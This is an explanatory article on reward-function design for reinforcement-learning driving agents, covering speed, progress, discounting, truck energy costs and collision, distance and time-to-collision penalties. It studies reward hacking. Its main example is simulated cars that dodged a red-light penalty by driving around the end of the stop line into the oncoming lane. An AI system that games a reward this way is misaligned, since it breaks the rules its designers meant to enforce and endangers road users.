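# Speed, Safety and Comfort in Reward Design for Autonomous Driving

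## How a reward function tells a car what to value

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to increase the total. In autonomous driving, the software steers, accelerates and brakes a car, which is nearly always simulated during training. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers, and a designer writes it. Most designers reward speed or distance gained and penalise crashes, getting dangerously close to other vehicles, and rough handling. A car can often arrive sooner by taking more risk, or ride more smoothly by taking longer, so the reward function also determines how much safety or comfort the car will give up for a given gain in speed, whether or not the designer intended it.

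In most learned driving software, the planner, which picks the car's path and speed, first learns by imitating recorded human driving. *DriveMLP* (2026) calls this the dominant approach, because it scales well to large collections of recordings. Reinforcement learning is used in two ways. The first is to train software from scratch in simulation, often by self-play, where it drives against copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic then becomes harder to handle as the software improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driver this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Self-play can produce driving unlike that of people, a weakness that *SPACeR* (2025) tries to correct. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar software on a map of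 Tartu in Estonia and judged its collision rate still too high for real roads. The second use is fine-tuning, where a planner that has already learned by imitation practises in simulation for reward. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), further imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised a released planner's success rate from 82.2% to 95.2% of test events, though the events were chosen based on how that planner fails, which may exaggerate the gain. *AXE* (2026) fine-tunes a planner in a similar way but leaves ride comfort out of the criteria for choosing a trajectory, and warns that the car can drive less smoothly than a person would.

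### The vocabulary, on one stretch of road

A car in the right-hand lane of a highway comes up behind a lorry driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The car could drive at 30 (108 km/h), and it can either stay behind the lorry or move out and pass. This choice comes up repeatedly in a simulator called highway-env. *Highway*, a page of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulator, describes a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles, on which the learning car makes one decision a second.

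The *state* is the car's situation, here the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours. An *action* is something the car can do in that state, and the Farama Foundation offers five: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, go faster, go slower, or carry on. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) defines it more exactly, as a rule that maps each state to a probability for each action. After each action, the simulator moves the traffic on by a second. The outcome is partly random, since the lorry may brake and the driver in the next lane may not make room. The reward function then assigns that second a number, the *reward*.

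One drive is an *episode*, and *termination* is whatever ends it. A highway-env episode ends when the car crashes, or after 40 seconds if it doesn't. Other designers also end the episode when the car strays from its path, reaches its goal or stands still for too long. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes these conditions in its review of around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city and highway driving. The car receives no more rewards once the episode ends.

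The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At one decision a second, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 leaves a reward ten seconds away with 90% of its value, and γ = 0.9 leaves it with 35%. A low γ makes the policy short-sighted. If the reward includes a small bonus for keeping to the right, as highway-env's does, a car with γ = 0 has no reason to move out and pass, because it would lose part of the bonus now and earn nothing for higher speed until its next decision. A high enough γ makes the pass worthwhile by including the speed reward from the seconds that follow.

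The policy learns when to pass by trying the manoeuvre, without labels marking it right or wrong. Training then shifts the policy's probabilities towards the actions that led to higher returns. The policy must also keep trying actions that currently look worse, in case that estimate is wrong. Some of these trials end in crashes, which is the main reason for training in a simulator.

A learning algorithm must be able to compare the returns from different drives. If each drive produced separate scores for minutes taken, near misses and jolts, neither of two drives might be better on every score, and the algorithm would have no basis for changing the policy in one direction rather than another. Designers therefore normally produce a single number by multiplying each aim's term by a weight and adding up the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*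 (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this weighted sum as the typical form. A minority of designers rank the aims or put limits on them instead.

### The highway-env reward

About the simplest reward that produces recognisable driving is the one in Farama Foundation's *Rewards*:

R = a · (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b · collision

Here v is the car's speed, and v_min and v_max are the ends of a range of speeds. The fraction rises from 0 at v_min to 1 at v_max, so the first term increases linearly with speed, up to a maximum of a. (Here a is a coefficient, not an action.) The second term is zero until the car hits something, when "collision" becomes 1 and the term subtracts b from the reward. Only the ratio of a to b reflects priorities, because doubling both doesn't change which drive scores higher.

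The formula deliberately omits any reward for keeping a safe distance. The Farama Foundation prefers the simplest possible rule and expects the car to learn to keep its distance, because the vehicle ahead could brake at any time and a car that hangs back crashes less often and so collects more reward. Whether the car learns this depends on the size of the crash penalty, which can be calculated.

In the Farama Foundation's source code, a is 0.4, b is 1, and the speed range is 20 to 30 m/s. Driving above that range adds no further reward, and driving below it brings no penalty. The lane bonus is 0.1 in the right-most lane and falls in equal steps to zero in the left-most. Behind the lorry, the car receives half the speed term and the full lane bonus, or 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 per second. One lane to the left at full speed, it receives 0.4 + 0.067 = 0.467 per second. The code then rescales every reward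 to between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 1.5. The table gives the returns over 40 seconds, without discounting and ignoring the time spent changing speed and lane.

| | Return before rescaling | Return after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| Pass, and stay in the second lane | 18.7 | 39.1 |
| Pass, and crash in the tenth second | about 3.5 | about 9 |

Before rescaling, the crash penalty b cancels only two and a half seconds of full-speed reward, and most of the loss from a crash comes from the thirty seconds of driving the car misses. If p is the chance that the pass ends in that crash, passing and following have equal expected reward before rescaling when 18.7(1 − p) + 3.5p = 12, which gives p of about 44%. After rescaling, the same calculation gives about 15%, so the reward favours passing even at a risk of one crash in seven attempts. No human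 driver would accept either risk. A trained policy need not crash that often, since in most traffic it can find a gap that carries little risk, but where no such gap exists, the reward still favours a dangerous pass if the risk is below the break-even figure.

The difference between 44% and 15% matters because the Farama Foundation justifies the rescaling by saying that shifting and scaling rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true of scaling, but it is true of shifting only if the car's actions don't affect the length of the episode. Here they do, so adding a constant to every second's reward also rewards the car for each second it survives. The Foundation forbids negative rewards for the same reason, since a car that expects to lose points every second may do best by crashing early to end the losses. Some published reward functions also have this fault.

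### Four groups of objectives

Highway-env rewards speed, penalises crashes and, with its lane bonus, encourages one rule of the road. It has nothing against a car that brakes and swerves hard enough to make its passengers ill. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort what designers reward into four groups that later work, such as *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), has taken over:

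- safety, through penalties for collisions or for signs of danger such as a short time to collision;
- progress, through speed, distance covered or arrival at a goal;
- comfort, through penalties for strong acceleration, jerk or sharp steering;
- traffic rules, through terms for keeping in lane, respecting the speed limit and the like.

The review breaks the reward functions in published papers into individual terms and assigns each term to a group. It sets aside terms whose only purpose is to aid learning, for instance by encouraging exploration. It reports no search procedure or total number of papers, so it cannot support exact proportions for the field, but it cites its examples at each point, so readers can count them.

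Abouelazm and colleagues found that most papers add the terms up. Of the 28 papers they cite on this point, thirteen use a plain sum, nine use a sum with hand-tuned weights, five switch between rewards according to the situation, and one ranks its objectives. "Most" is therefore accurate for the two kinds of sum together (22 of 28), but the plain sum alone accounts for slightly less than half. They object that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress. That is true of the formula as written, but the sizes of the terms also act as weights. For example, a collision penalty of 100 beside a speed reward of at most 1 gives avoiding collisions a high priority. The bigger problem is that such priorities are hard to read from the numbers because, as they point out, the effect of a hand-set collision penalty depends on the size of everything else in the sum.

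None of the papers adapted its reward to the driving context, such as the region, the weather, or whether the road is a city street or a highway. Weights chosen for a dry highway therefore also apply to a wet one. No industry standard defines the four groups in a form that a reward function could use. The established safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, deal with other aspects of safety. Progress has no agreed definition, and the prevailing comfort standard measures vibration at the passenger's spine. As a result, two papers can both report safe and efficient driving while measuring different things.

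Delavari and colleagues list collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre among the most frequent reward terms in the CARLA literature. A collision penalty gives a signal only when the car hits something, while the other two terms give one at every step, so nearly all the feedback during an ordinary drive concerns speed and position.

### Proxies, hints and Goodhart's law

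Presumably the designer of a driving system wants people to reach their destinations unhurt and without needless delay. The highway-env car has no destination, and its speed serves as a *proxy*, a quantity that designers reward because it usually goes along with what they want. Proxies are popular because they allow frequent feedback. A car rewarded only on arrival would have made hundreds or thousands of decisions by then, with no indication of which ones had helped, whereas a car can be rewarded for its speed every second. As a compromise, Sisask and colleagues rewarded their cars at waypoints along the route, about five seconds of driving apart.

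A *shaping reward*, by contrast, is a hint added to speed up learning, and it rewards behaviour that the designer does not value in itself. If learning were instant, the designer would drop the shaping rewards but would still need a proxy for anything that could not be measured directly. In practice, the same term can serve as both a proxy and a shaping reward. Li and colleagues give the example of a reward for staying near the centre of the lane, which quickly teaches a car to keep on the road. Combined with the usual safety terms, it can also leave the car trailing a slow vehicle indefinitely, since pulling out means leaving the centre of the lane and accepting some risk before any benefit arrives. They quote an earlier survey's advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", but concede that shaping works well enough in practice that designers still use it.

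The general danger with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, Sisask and colleagues wanted the Tartu cars to stop at red lights, so they penalised them for crossing the stop line on red. But each stop line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane, going round the end of the line and driving through the red light.

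This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected when they tested the cars in CARLA. The other 84% occurred because CARLA and the training reward defined running a red light differently. CARLA counts a violation when the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line, but the training reward did not penalize this.

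Sisask and colleagues propose an obvious remedy for the first fault, which is to penalise driving through the junction on red in any lane. They also wanted their cars to give way at stop lines, but report that they have not yet found a general procedure for deciding whether a car has done so. The reward cannot include giving way until somebody finds one, so they suggest learning that behaviour from recordings of human drivers instead.

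## Speed, progress and efficiency are different quantities

A passenger who asks for an efficient trip usually wants a quick one. A haulage company wants a cheap one, counting both driver time and energy, and a road authority may want the road to carry as many vehicles per hour as possible. Few reward functions measure any of these directly. Abouelazm and colleagues cite eight papers that reward the car's speed at each step, five that reward distance travelled, and five that penalise deviation from a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit. They cite only four that reward reaching the goal and two that penalise every time step. The choice also depends on the task. In the survey by Li and colleagues, rewards for lane changing mostly use speed or progress through traffic, while those for junctions often use the time taken to get through.

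The exact formulas are hard to find. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten papers in detail and found only one that fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. They got the missing details of the other nine by writing to the papers' authors.

The terms are easiest to compare by their totals over a whole drive. In the table below, v is the car's speed, v* is a target speed, α is the angle between the car's heading and the lane direction, and T is the duration of the drive in seconds. The designer chooses the constants c and b.

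| Term | Reward | Undiscounted total over the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Raw speed, or distance travelled | v per second | distance driven, in any direction |
| Speed along the lane | v · cos α per second | distance driven in the lane's direction |
| Route progress | fall in the remaining route length | route length, if the car arrives |
| Time penalty | −c per second | −cT |
| Deviation from a target speed | −\|v − v*\| per second | distance driven minus v*T, if the car never exceeds v* |
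| Acceleration | change in speed | final speed minus initial speed |
| Overtaking bonus | b per vehicle passed | b times the number of passes |

Raw speed and distance travelled share a row because the distance a car covers in one time step is its speed multiplied by the step's duration. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the CARLA simulator in 2017, gave the car 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. The acceleration term has little effect over a whole drive, because reaching 60 km/h from rest earns 3 points, the same as driving three metres, and the car loses them when it stops.

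### Circles, wrong turns and slow traffic

A car that circles a roundabout at 30 km/h earns as much from a raw speed reward as one that drives to its destination at the same speed. Rewarding speed along the lane doesn't separate the two, because the circling car is following its lane correctly. This reward multiplies speed by the cosine of the car's angle to the lane, so it does turn negative when the car faces the wrong way (cos 180° = −1). Jaritz and colleagues used a version of it in 2018 for a racing game, where the track always leads to the finish. In a city, a car can miss its turn, continue in the correct lane and still receive the full reward.

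Route progress handles all of these cases because it depends on how much of the route remains. A lap of the roundabout leaves the remaining distance unchanged, so it earns nothing overall, provided the designer subtracts points for lost ground as well as adding them for ground gained. Otherwise the car can collect points on the part of each lap that brings it closer to its goal and lose none on the rest. Knox and colleagues describe such circling as a common fault in reinforcement learning generally, but found no blatant case in the published work on driving. They suspect designers had already adjusted their rewards by trial and error until such behaviour disappeared.

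If the reward measures progress by the straight-line distance to the goal, a car that must first drive away from the goal to reach a bridge loses points for taking the correct route. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore recommend measuring distance along the route.

A metre of progress is not always worth the same to a passenger. Knox and colleagues consider a reward equal to the share of the route completed at each step, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip. They compare a car that always stops halfway with a car that completes half of its trips and never sets out on the others. Both average 0.5 per trip, but the researchers would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always abandons them halfway. A better measure would have to account for how useful each drop-off point is to the passenger, which depends on things the car can't observe, such as whether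 someone going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or a snack.

*Optimizing Low-Speed Autonomous Driving* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing progress by the distance driven to discourage detours. The paper uses AWS DeepRacer, a platform for small simulated race cars, with a top speed of 1 m/s. Because the distance is close to zero when a car barely moves, the formula adds a small constant to the denominator. However, a car that follows the route exactly earns about 1 point per step at any normal speed, so driving the route at half speed takes twice as many steps and earns about twice the total reward.

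Rewarding a target speed causes trouble in dense traffic. Huegle and colleagues, in a 2019 paper on highway driving, gave the car 1 point every two seconds, minus the fraction by which its speed differed from the target, and minus 0.01 for each lane change. Suppose the target is 30 m/s and the car is stuck behind a lorry at 25 m/s. It loses one sixth of a point every two seconds, so a lane change that restores full speed makes up for its penalty in about an eighth of a second. If every lane is moving at 25 m/s, the car can't avoid the loss by changing lanes, but the penalty is so small that it does little to discourage weaving between lanes in search of a gap.

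Abouelazm and colleagues suggest calculating the target speed from traffic density, weather and other conditions, though they expect this to be difficult on real roads. Toromanoff and colleagues did something similar in CARLA in 2020 by lowering the target for traffic lights and obstacles. Their formula used information that the simulator provided only during training. It also left the car less to work out, because the designers had already decided how fast it should go in each situation.

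The overtaking bonus rewards a manoeuvre that may not shorten the trip. A car that passes a van just before a red light gains no time, and a car that dropped back and passed the same van again would collect the bonus twice. In practice, the bonus can also be too small to matter. Min and colleagues (2019) gave 0.5 points for each pass and subtracted 0.25 for each lane change, alongside a speed reward of up to 1 point per simulator step. If the simulator ran at 30 steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assume, a kilometre at full speed earned 1,350 points. The 17 passes that Knox and colleagues estimate for a good drive, with one lane change each, added about 4 points.

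### Over a fixed route, speed cancels out

Suppose a car receives its speed as a reward at every step, and the episode ends when it reaches its destination. If each step lasts Δt seconds and the route is L metres long, then

v₁Δt + v₂Δt + … + v_NΔt = L

and the total reward is

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N = L/Δt.

Without discounting, a reward proportional to speed at each step adds up to the same total over a given distance however fast the car drives, so it gives the car no incentive to arrive sooner. A faster car collects more reward per step but takes fewer steps, and the two effects cancel exactly. Liang and colleagues (2018), for example, rewarded a car in CARLA with its speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, a kilometre takes one minute, or 600 steps, and yields 36,000 points. At 30 km/h, it takes two minutes, or 1,200 steps, and yields the same total.

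Adding a constant to the reward breaks the tie. If the car receives kv + m per second, its total is kL + mT. The first part is the same for every completed drive, so the sign of m decides whether the car should hurry:

- If m is negative, it acts as a time penalty. Min and colleagues rewarded (v − 40)/40 per step, with v in km/h, which gives 1,350 points for a kilometre at 80 km/h and 900 at 60 km/h.
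- If m is zero, the speed makes no difference.
- If m is positive, the car earns more by taking longer.

Toromanoff and colleagues' formula is of the last kind whenever the target is below 40 km/h. With a target of 30 km/h, it gives 1 point per step at 30 km/h and 0.75 at 20 km/h. Over a kilometre, the car would earn 1,200 points at 30 km/h and 1,350 at 20 km/h. They avoided this problem during training by using an endless route and ending each episode only when the car made a mistake, so it couldn't earn extra points by delaying its arrival.

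Highway-env's rescaled reward would have the same fault on a route of fixed length. If the episode ended after 1.2 km, a car in the right-hand lane would earn 40 points at 30 m/s and 44 at 20 m/s. The faster car earns more in highway-env only because every episode lasts 40 seconds, regardless of distance.

A safety term can end up rewarding time spent on the road, as in a 2020 reward function by Wang and colleagues. It gives points for keeping away from other vehicles, about 7.5 per second on an empty road. The car also sets its own target speed, so it can slow down without being penalised for missing the target. With the figures that Knox and colleagues give for a kilometre of empty road, including 100 points for arrival, a drive at 60 km/h earns about 550 points and a drive at 30 km/h about 1,000, because the slower drive collects safety points for twice as long.

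### Where the preference for speed comes from

If a plain speed reward adds up to the same total over a fixed route at any speed, trained cars must drive fast for some other reason. In highway-env, the reason is the fixed length of the episode.

A time limit on a fixed route has a weaker effect. Several of the CARLA papers set the limit to the time needed to drive the route at 10 km/h. A car averaging 9 km/h runs out of time and loses the reward for the last tenth of the route. Cars averaging 15 and 50 km/h both finish and earn the same reward.

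The most common source is the discount factor. Suppose the car receives a point for each metre and drives at a constant speed v, completing the route in N steps. Its discounted return is

G = vΔt · (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, Δt/(1 − γ) is 10 seconds. On a drive that lasts much longer than this, γᴺ is close to zero, so the return is roughly the distance the car covers in 10 seconds at speed v, and the length of the route hardly affects it.

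| | Return at 10 m/s | Return at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km route, no discounting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 km route, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 199 |
| 50 m route, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 44 |

Without discounting, the return on the long route does not depend on speed. Discounting makes it almost proportional to speed. On the short route, which takes only a few seconds, discounting favors higher speeds only slightly. The same speed reward can therefore create very different incentives to drive fast, depending on the discounting and the length of the route.

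The horizon, meaning the step length divided by 1 − γ, varies widely between papers. It is 1 second for Liang and colleagues (γ = 0.9, steps of 0.1 seconds) and 200 seconds for Huegle and colleagues (γ = 0.99, steps of 2 seconds). Designers rarely choose the horizon to express how much the passenger's time is worth. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm and calculate returns without it, because a drive with a definite end doesn't need it.

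Discounting also distorts reward terms that would otherwise measure travel time correctly. Without discounting, a penalty of c per second adds up to −cT over a trip of T seconds, so the penalty for a two-minute trip is twice that for a one-minute trip. With a ten-second horizon, the penalty for either trip is about 10c when the car sets out, and the longer trip's is only 0.2% larger. A bonus for arriving has a similar problem, since a reward 100 seconds away keeps only about 0.004% of its value. A designer who wants a time penalty to represent travel time needs a horizon comparable to the length of the trip. LeTS-Drive (Cai et al., 2019) achieves this by subtracting 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and using no discounting.

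### The same gain in speed saves less and less time

A reward that increases linearly with speed gives the same extra reward for going from 30 to 40 km/h as for going from 100 to 110 km/h, but the first change saves the passenger far more time. Over 10 km, the first cuts the journey from 20 minutes to 15, while the second saves about 33 seconds of a 6-minute journey.

Travel time is distance divided by speed, so over a fixed distance, a small increase in speed v saves time in proportion to 1/v². At three times the speed, the same increase saves one ninth as much. Most of the possible time savings on a mixed journey are therefore in the slow parts. If a car drives 5 km at 30 km/h and 5 km at 90 km/h, raising the lower speed by 10 km/h saves two and a half minutes, while raising the higher speed by the same amount saves 20 seconds.

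An undiscounted time penalty reflects this automatically, but a reward linear in speed, in an episode of fixed length, gives the car too much incentive to take risks for extra speed when it is already driving fast.

### The cheapest speed for a truck

For a truck operator, driving faster saves wages but uses more energy, because air resistance increases with the square of speed. If c is the cost of one second of the driver's time and bv² is the cost of pushing through the air for one metre, the cost per metre at a constant speed is

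C(v) = c/v + bv² + r

where r is the cost of rolling resistance, which hardly depends on speed. The cost is lowest where its slope, −c/v² + 2bv, is zero:

v = (c/2b)^(1/3).

Rolling resistance raises the cost of the trip but doesn't change the best speed. Because of the cube root, that speed is fairly insensitive to prices. Doubling the cost of the driver's time would raise it by only 26%.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) provides the figures for a 44-tonne electric truck. The driver costs €50 per hour, or €0.0139 per second, and electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. With the paper's values for the truck's shape and size, air resistance is 3.6v² newtons, so b is €0.0000005. The cheapest speed is then 24.04 m/s, or 86.5 km/h, and a 3 km trip costs €3.68.

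| Constant speed | Time for 3 km | Driver | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 300 s | €4.17 | €1.23 | €5.40 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 150 s | €2.08 | €1.68 | €3.76 |
| 24.04 m/s (86.5 km/h) | 125 s | €1.73 | €1.95 | €3.68 |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 100 s | €1.39 | €2.43 | €3.82 |

The total changes by less than 4% between 20 and 30 m/s. A reward proportional to speed would be 50% higher at 30 m/s, even though driving at that speed is slightly more expensive.

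The formula assumes a flat road and a truck that never has to slow down. To see what happens in traffic, Pathare and colleagues trained a simulated truck on 3 km of three-lane highway. Each second, it could adjust its desired speed by 1 m/s, choose a gap of one, two or three seconds to the vehicle ahead, change lane, or carry on. Its reward had three parts, all in euros. The first was €4.41 for arriving, minus €1,000 for a collision, and the other two were the cost of the driver and the cost of the electricity. The trained software takes the relative weights of these parts as an input, so the researchers could test 500 weightings without retraining it. They ran each weighting five times and discarded any that led to a collision. Of the rest, they kept those that no other weighting beat on both driver cost and energy cost.

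| Traffic | Weightings kept | Arrived on all five runs | Average speeds of those that arrived | Cheapest complete trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 19.0–23.0 m/s | €3.74, at about 21 m/s |
| Medium (7 vehicles per 400 m) | 22 | 11 | 19.4–22.1 m/s | €3.90, at 20.8 m/s |
| High (13 vehicles per 400 m) | 17 | 5 | 18.4–20.5 m/s | €3.77, at 19.4 m/s |

Denser traffic kept the truck further below its ideal speed, but the cheapest trips still cost only 2% to 6% more than the formula's minimum. The figure for high traffic was lower than the one for medium traffic, but it comes from five runs that were also slightly shorter on average, so it isn't good evidence that congestion saves money.

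Pathare and colleagues report that on an empty road the learned driving closely matches the formula. The lowest costs do match, but the learned driving reached its lowest cost at a speed about 3 m/s below the calculated one. With the fastest weighting, the truck averaged 23.0 m/s at a cost of €4.15, while the formula gives about €3.68 for that speed. Nearly all of the difference is energy. They suggest that small variations in speed are partly responsible, since air resistance magnifies their effect. Such variations can't explain much of the difference, because the truck's speed would need a standard deviation of about 10 m/s, which is hardly possible when it averages 23 m/s and can't exceed 25. A likelier cause is acceleration, which the constant-speed formula leaves out. Accelerating the 44-tonne truck from 20 to 23.6 m/s uses about 48 cents of electricity, roughly the size of the gap.

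Some weightings produced a truck that hardly moved. On the empty road, two such trucks averaged less than 2 m/s and covered about 350 metres before the 200-second time limit. Each used at most 20 cents of electricity and cost just under €3 in total, less than any complete trip, because the time limit capped the driver cost at about €2.80 however much of the route remained. Per metre, these drives cost more than six times as much as a successful one.

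Without discounting, the €4.41 for arriving makes the full trip worthwhile. Driving at the best speed yields a profit of €0.73, while standing still loses €2.78. But the study used a discount factor of 0.98 with one-second steps, so the arrival payment, two minutes away, shrinks to about 36 cents. If the three parts have equal weight, the discounted value of the trip is about −€1.00, compared with −€0.68 for standing still. Discounting therefore makes standing still the better choice, which probably helps explain why some of the trucks didn't arrive.

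The experiment is good evidence that learned driving can come close to the cheapest possible trip when the reward contains actual costs. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because five runs of 3 km give only 15 km of driving per weighting, far too little to estimate a crash rate.

### The case for speed as a proxy

Despite these problems, rewarding speed has advantages. A car can measure its speed at every step without a map, a route or a destination, which is useful in highway-env, where there is no remaining distance to measure. The frequent feedback also speeds up learning. On a clear road along a fixed route, driving faster does get the car there sooner.

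Route progress keeps most of these advantages. Like speed, it gives a signal at every step, but it doesn't reward the car for circling or taking a wrong turn. It requires a route, which most driving tasks already have. Li and colleagues note that some recent work has moved to simpler rewards based on completing the route, which made it practical to train on very large amounts of simulated driving. A progress reward still doesn't specify the value of a minute. Without discounting, a fast trip and a slow one earn the same total, as they do with a speed reward.

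Knox and colleagues warn that a hint in the reward may help the car improve quickly at first but lower the best performance it can eventually reach. Most of the papers in which they found such hints didn't compare trained cars by total reward, so it's hard to tell whether bad driving came from incomplete training or from the reward itself.

There is a way to give frequent hints without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell published it in 1999, and it works by assigning each state a score Φ, which must be zero when the episode ends. For driving, Φ can be minus the remaining distance. At each step, the designer adds

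γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward. When the discounted hints are added up, all the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which here is the length of the route. Every drive from the same starting point receives this same total, so the hints can't make one drive better than another. They tell the car at each step whether it is getting closer, while the rest of the reward determines how much it should hurry. The designer then has to put an explicit price on time.

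## How collisions and risk enter the reward

A penalty on travel time encourages the car to drive faster, so the safety terms have to discourage it from driving dangerously. Some of these terms penalise crashes, while others penalise situations in which a crash is likely.

### Penalties for crashing

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty x:

r = −x if the car hits something, and 0 otherwise.

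Abouelazm and colleagues cite twelve papers that use a fixed crash penalty, and highway-env uses one too. The penalty is the same for scraping a bumper as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, so once a crash is unavoidable, the car has no incentive to brake. If the reward includes speed, the car even earns slightly more by driving at full speed until the impact. "When a reward function prefers a crash to staying parked" covers how large the penalty must be.

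A more refined penalty grows with v, the car's speed at impact:

r = −x(v² + 0.5).

*LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) sets x to 1,000 for a simulated car driving through crowds of pedestrians. With v in metres per second, the penalty for a collision is 1,500 points at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s. Because of the 0.5, even a collision at almost zero speed loses 500 points. The reward also subtracts one point per second, so the slower collision is as bad as 25 minutes of delay and the faster one as bad as about 28 hours.

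Squaring the speed makes the penalty rise roughly in line with the car's kinetic energy, but at city speeds a pedestrian's risk of death rises faster than that. Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian Fatality Risk as a Function of Car Impact Speed*, found that adults struck by the front of a car were more than twice as likely to die at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as at 30 km/h. The squared penalty at 50 km/h is only 1.6 times the penalty at 40 km/h and 2.8 times the penalty at 30 km/h.

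A small increase in driving speed can also cause a large increase in impact speed. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 50 km/h, it stops in 26 metres. From 60 km/h, it is still travelling at 41 km/h after 26 metres. A penalty based on impact speed therefore encourages the car to slow down before a possible hazard and to brake when a crash is unavoidable.

The formula uses the car's own speed, which can be a poor measure of the collision's severity. A car travelling at 30 m/s receives the same penalty (900.5x) whether it hits a wall or the back of a lorry moving at 25 m/s. Using the difference in speed would reduce the penalty for hitting the lorry to 25.5x.

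Designers can also set a different penalty for each type of victim:

r = −x_k, where k is a pedestrian, a vehicle or a static obstacle.

Abouelazm and colleagues cite two papers that set the collision penalty, x_k, according to what the car hits. This makes the designer's priorities easier to see, but the harm also depends on speed. Hitting a wall at 100 km/h may kill the passengers, while nudging a pedestrian at walking pace may injure nobody. Multiplying x_k by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed, would account for both factors. Two other papers use the collision damage that the simulator calculates, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider extremely difficult to work out for a real crash.

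### Penalties for getting too close

All of these terms are zero for a near miss. Four papers in the review extend the crash penalty to near misses, and others use a penalty that grows as the car gets closer to an obstacle. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, used this formula for the distance d to the vehicle ahead:

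r = exp(−(d − d_safe)²/(10·d_safe)) − 1 if d < d_safe, and 0 otherwise.

If the safe distance d_safe is 40 metres, the penalty is 0.22 at 30 metres, 0.63 at 20, 0.90 at 10 and 0.95 at 5. Backing off from 30 metres to 40 therefore reduces the penalty much more than backing off from 5 metres to 10, even though the second change is far more urgent.

A fixed safe distance also ignores speed. Twenty metres is plenty in a queue moving at 5 m/s, but at 30 m/s the car covers it in two thirds of a second. A penalty that depends only on distance can encourage speeding. Suppose a car loses 0.2 points per second while it drives past a 20-metre row of parked vehicles. It loses 0.8 points at 5 m/s but only 0.4 at 10 m/s, because it gets past them sooner.

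Baheri and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded simulated drives to predict the traffic over the next few steps, and penalised the car whenever a predicted state broke a minimum-gap rule. In 3,000 test runs on a simulated three-lane highway, the car crashed significantly less often than one trained with the gap rule alone. The car receives no penalty for a near miss that the network fails to predict, so the benefit depends on the quality of the predictions.

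### Headway and time to collision

Headway accounts for the car's own speed v by dividing the gap by it:

headway = d/v.

A designer can penalise the car when its headway falls below a threshold. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, advises drivers to stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead and warns that shorter headways increase the risk of rear-end collisions. The threshold varies by country, from 0.9 seconds in Germany to 3 seconds in rural Sweden (Mamdoohi, Fallah Zavareh et al., 2014, *Comparative Analysis of Safety Performance Indicators Based on Inductive Loop Detector Data*).

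Some designers use headway to measure efficiency instead of safety, as in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), because a car that falls far behind the one ahead wastes time and road space. A headway term can therefore reward either a longer or a shorter gap.

The main weakness of headway as a safety measure is that it ignores the speed of the vehicle ahead. Time to collision includes it. If v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the vehicle in front, then

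time to collision = d/(v_r − v_f),

as long as the car behind is faster. Otherwise the two never meet. The table compares two cars with the same headway.

| | Steady following | Closing in |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the vehicle ahead | 30 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Gap | 27 m | 27 m |
| Headway | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Time to collision | none | 1.5 s |

The first car can continue for hours without a crash, provided the vehicle ahead doesn't brake hard. The second must act at once. If it takes one second to react, it will have 9 metres left and need to brake at 18 m/s² to avoid a collision. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that calculates safe distances, gives 12 m/s² as the braking limit for modern cars, and the road surface often lowers it. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision because a low value indicates that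 the situation demands an immediate response, while a short headway does not necessarily indicate this.

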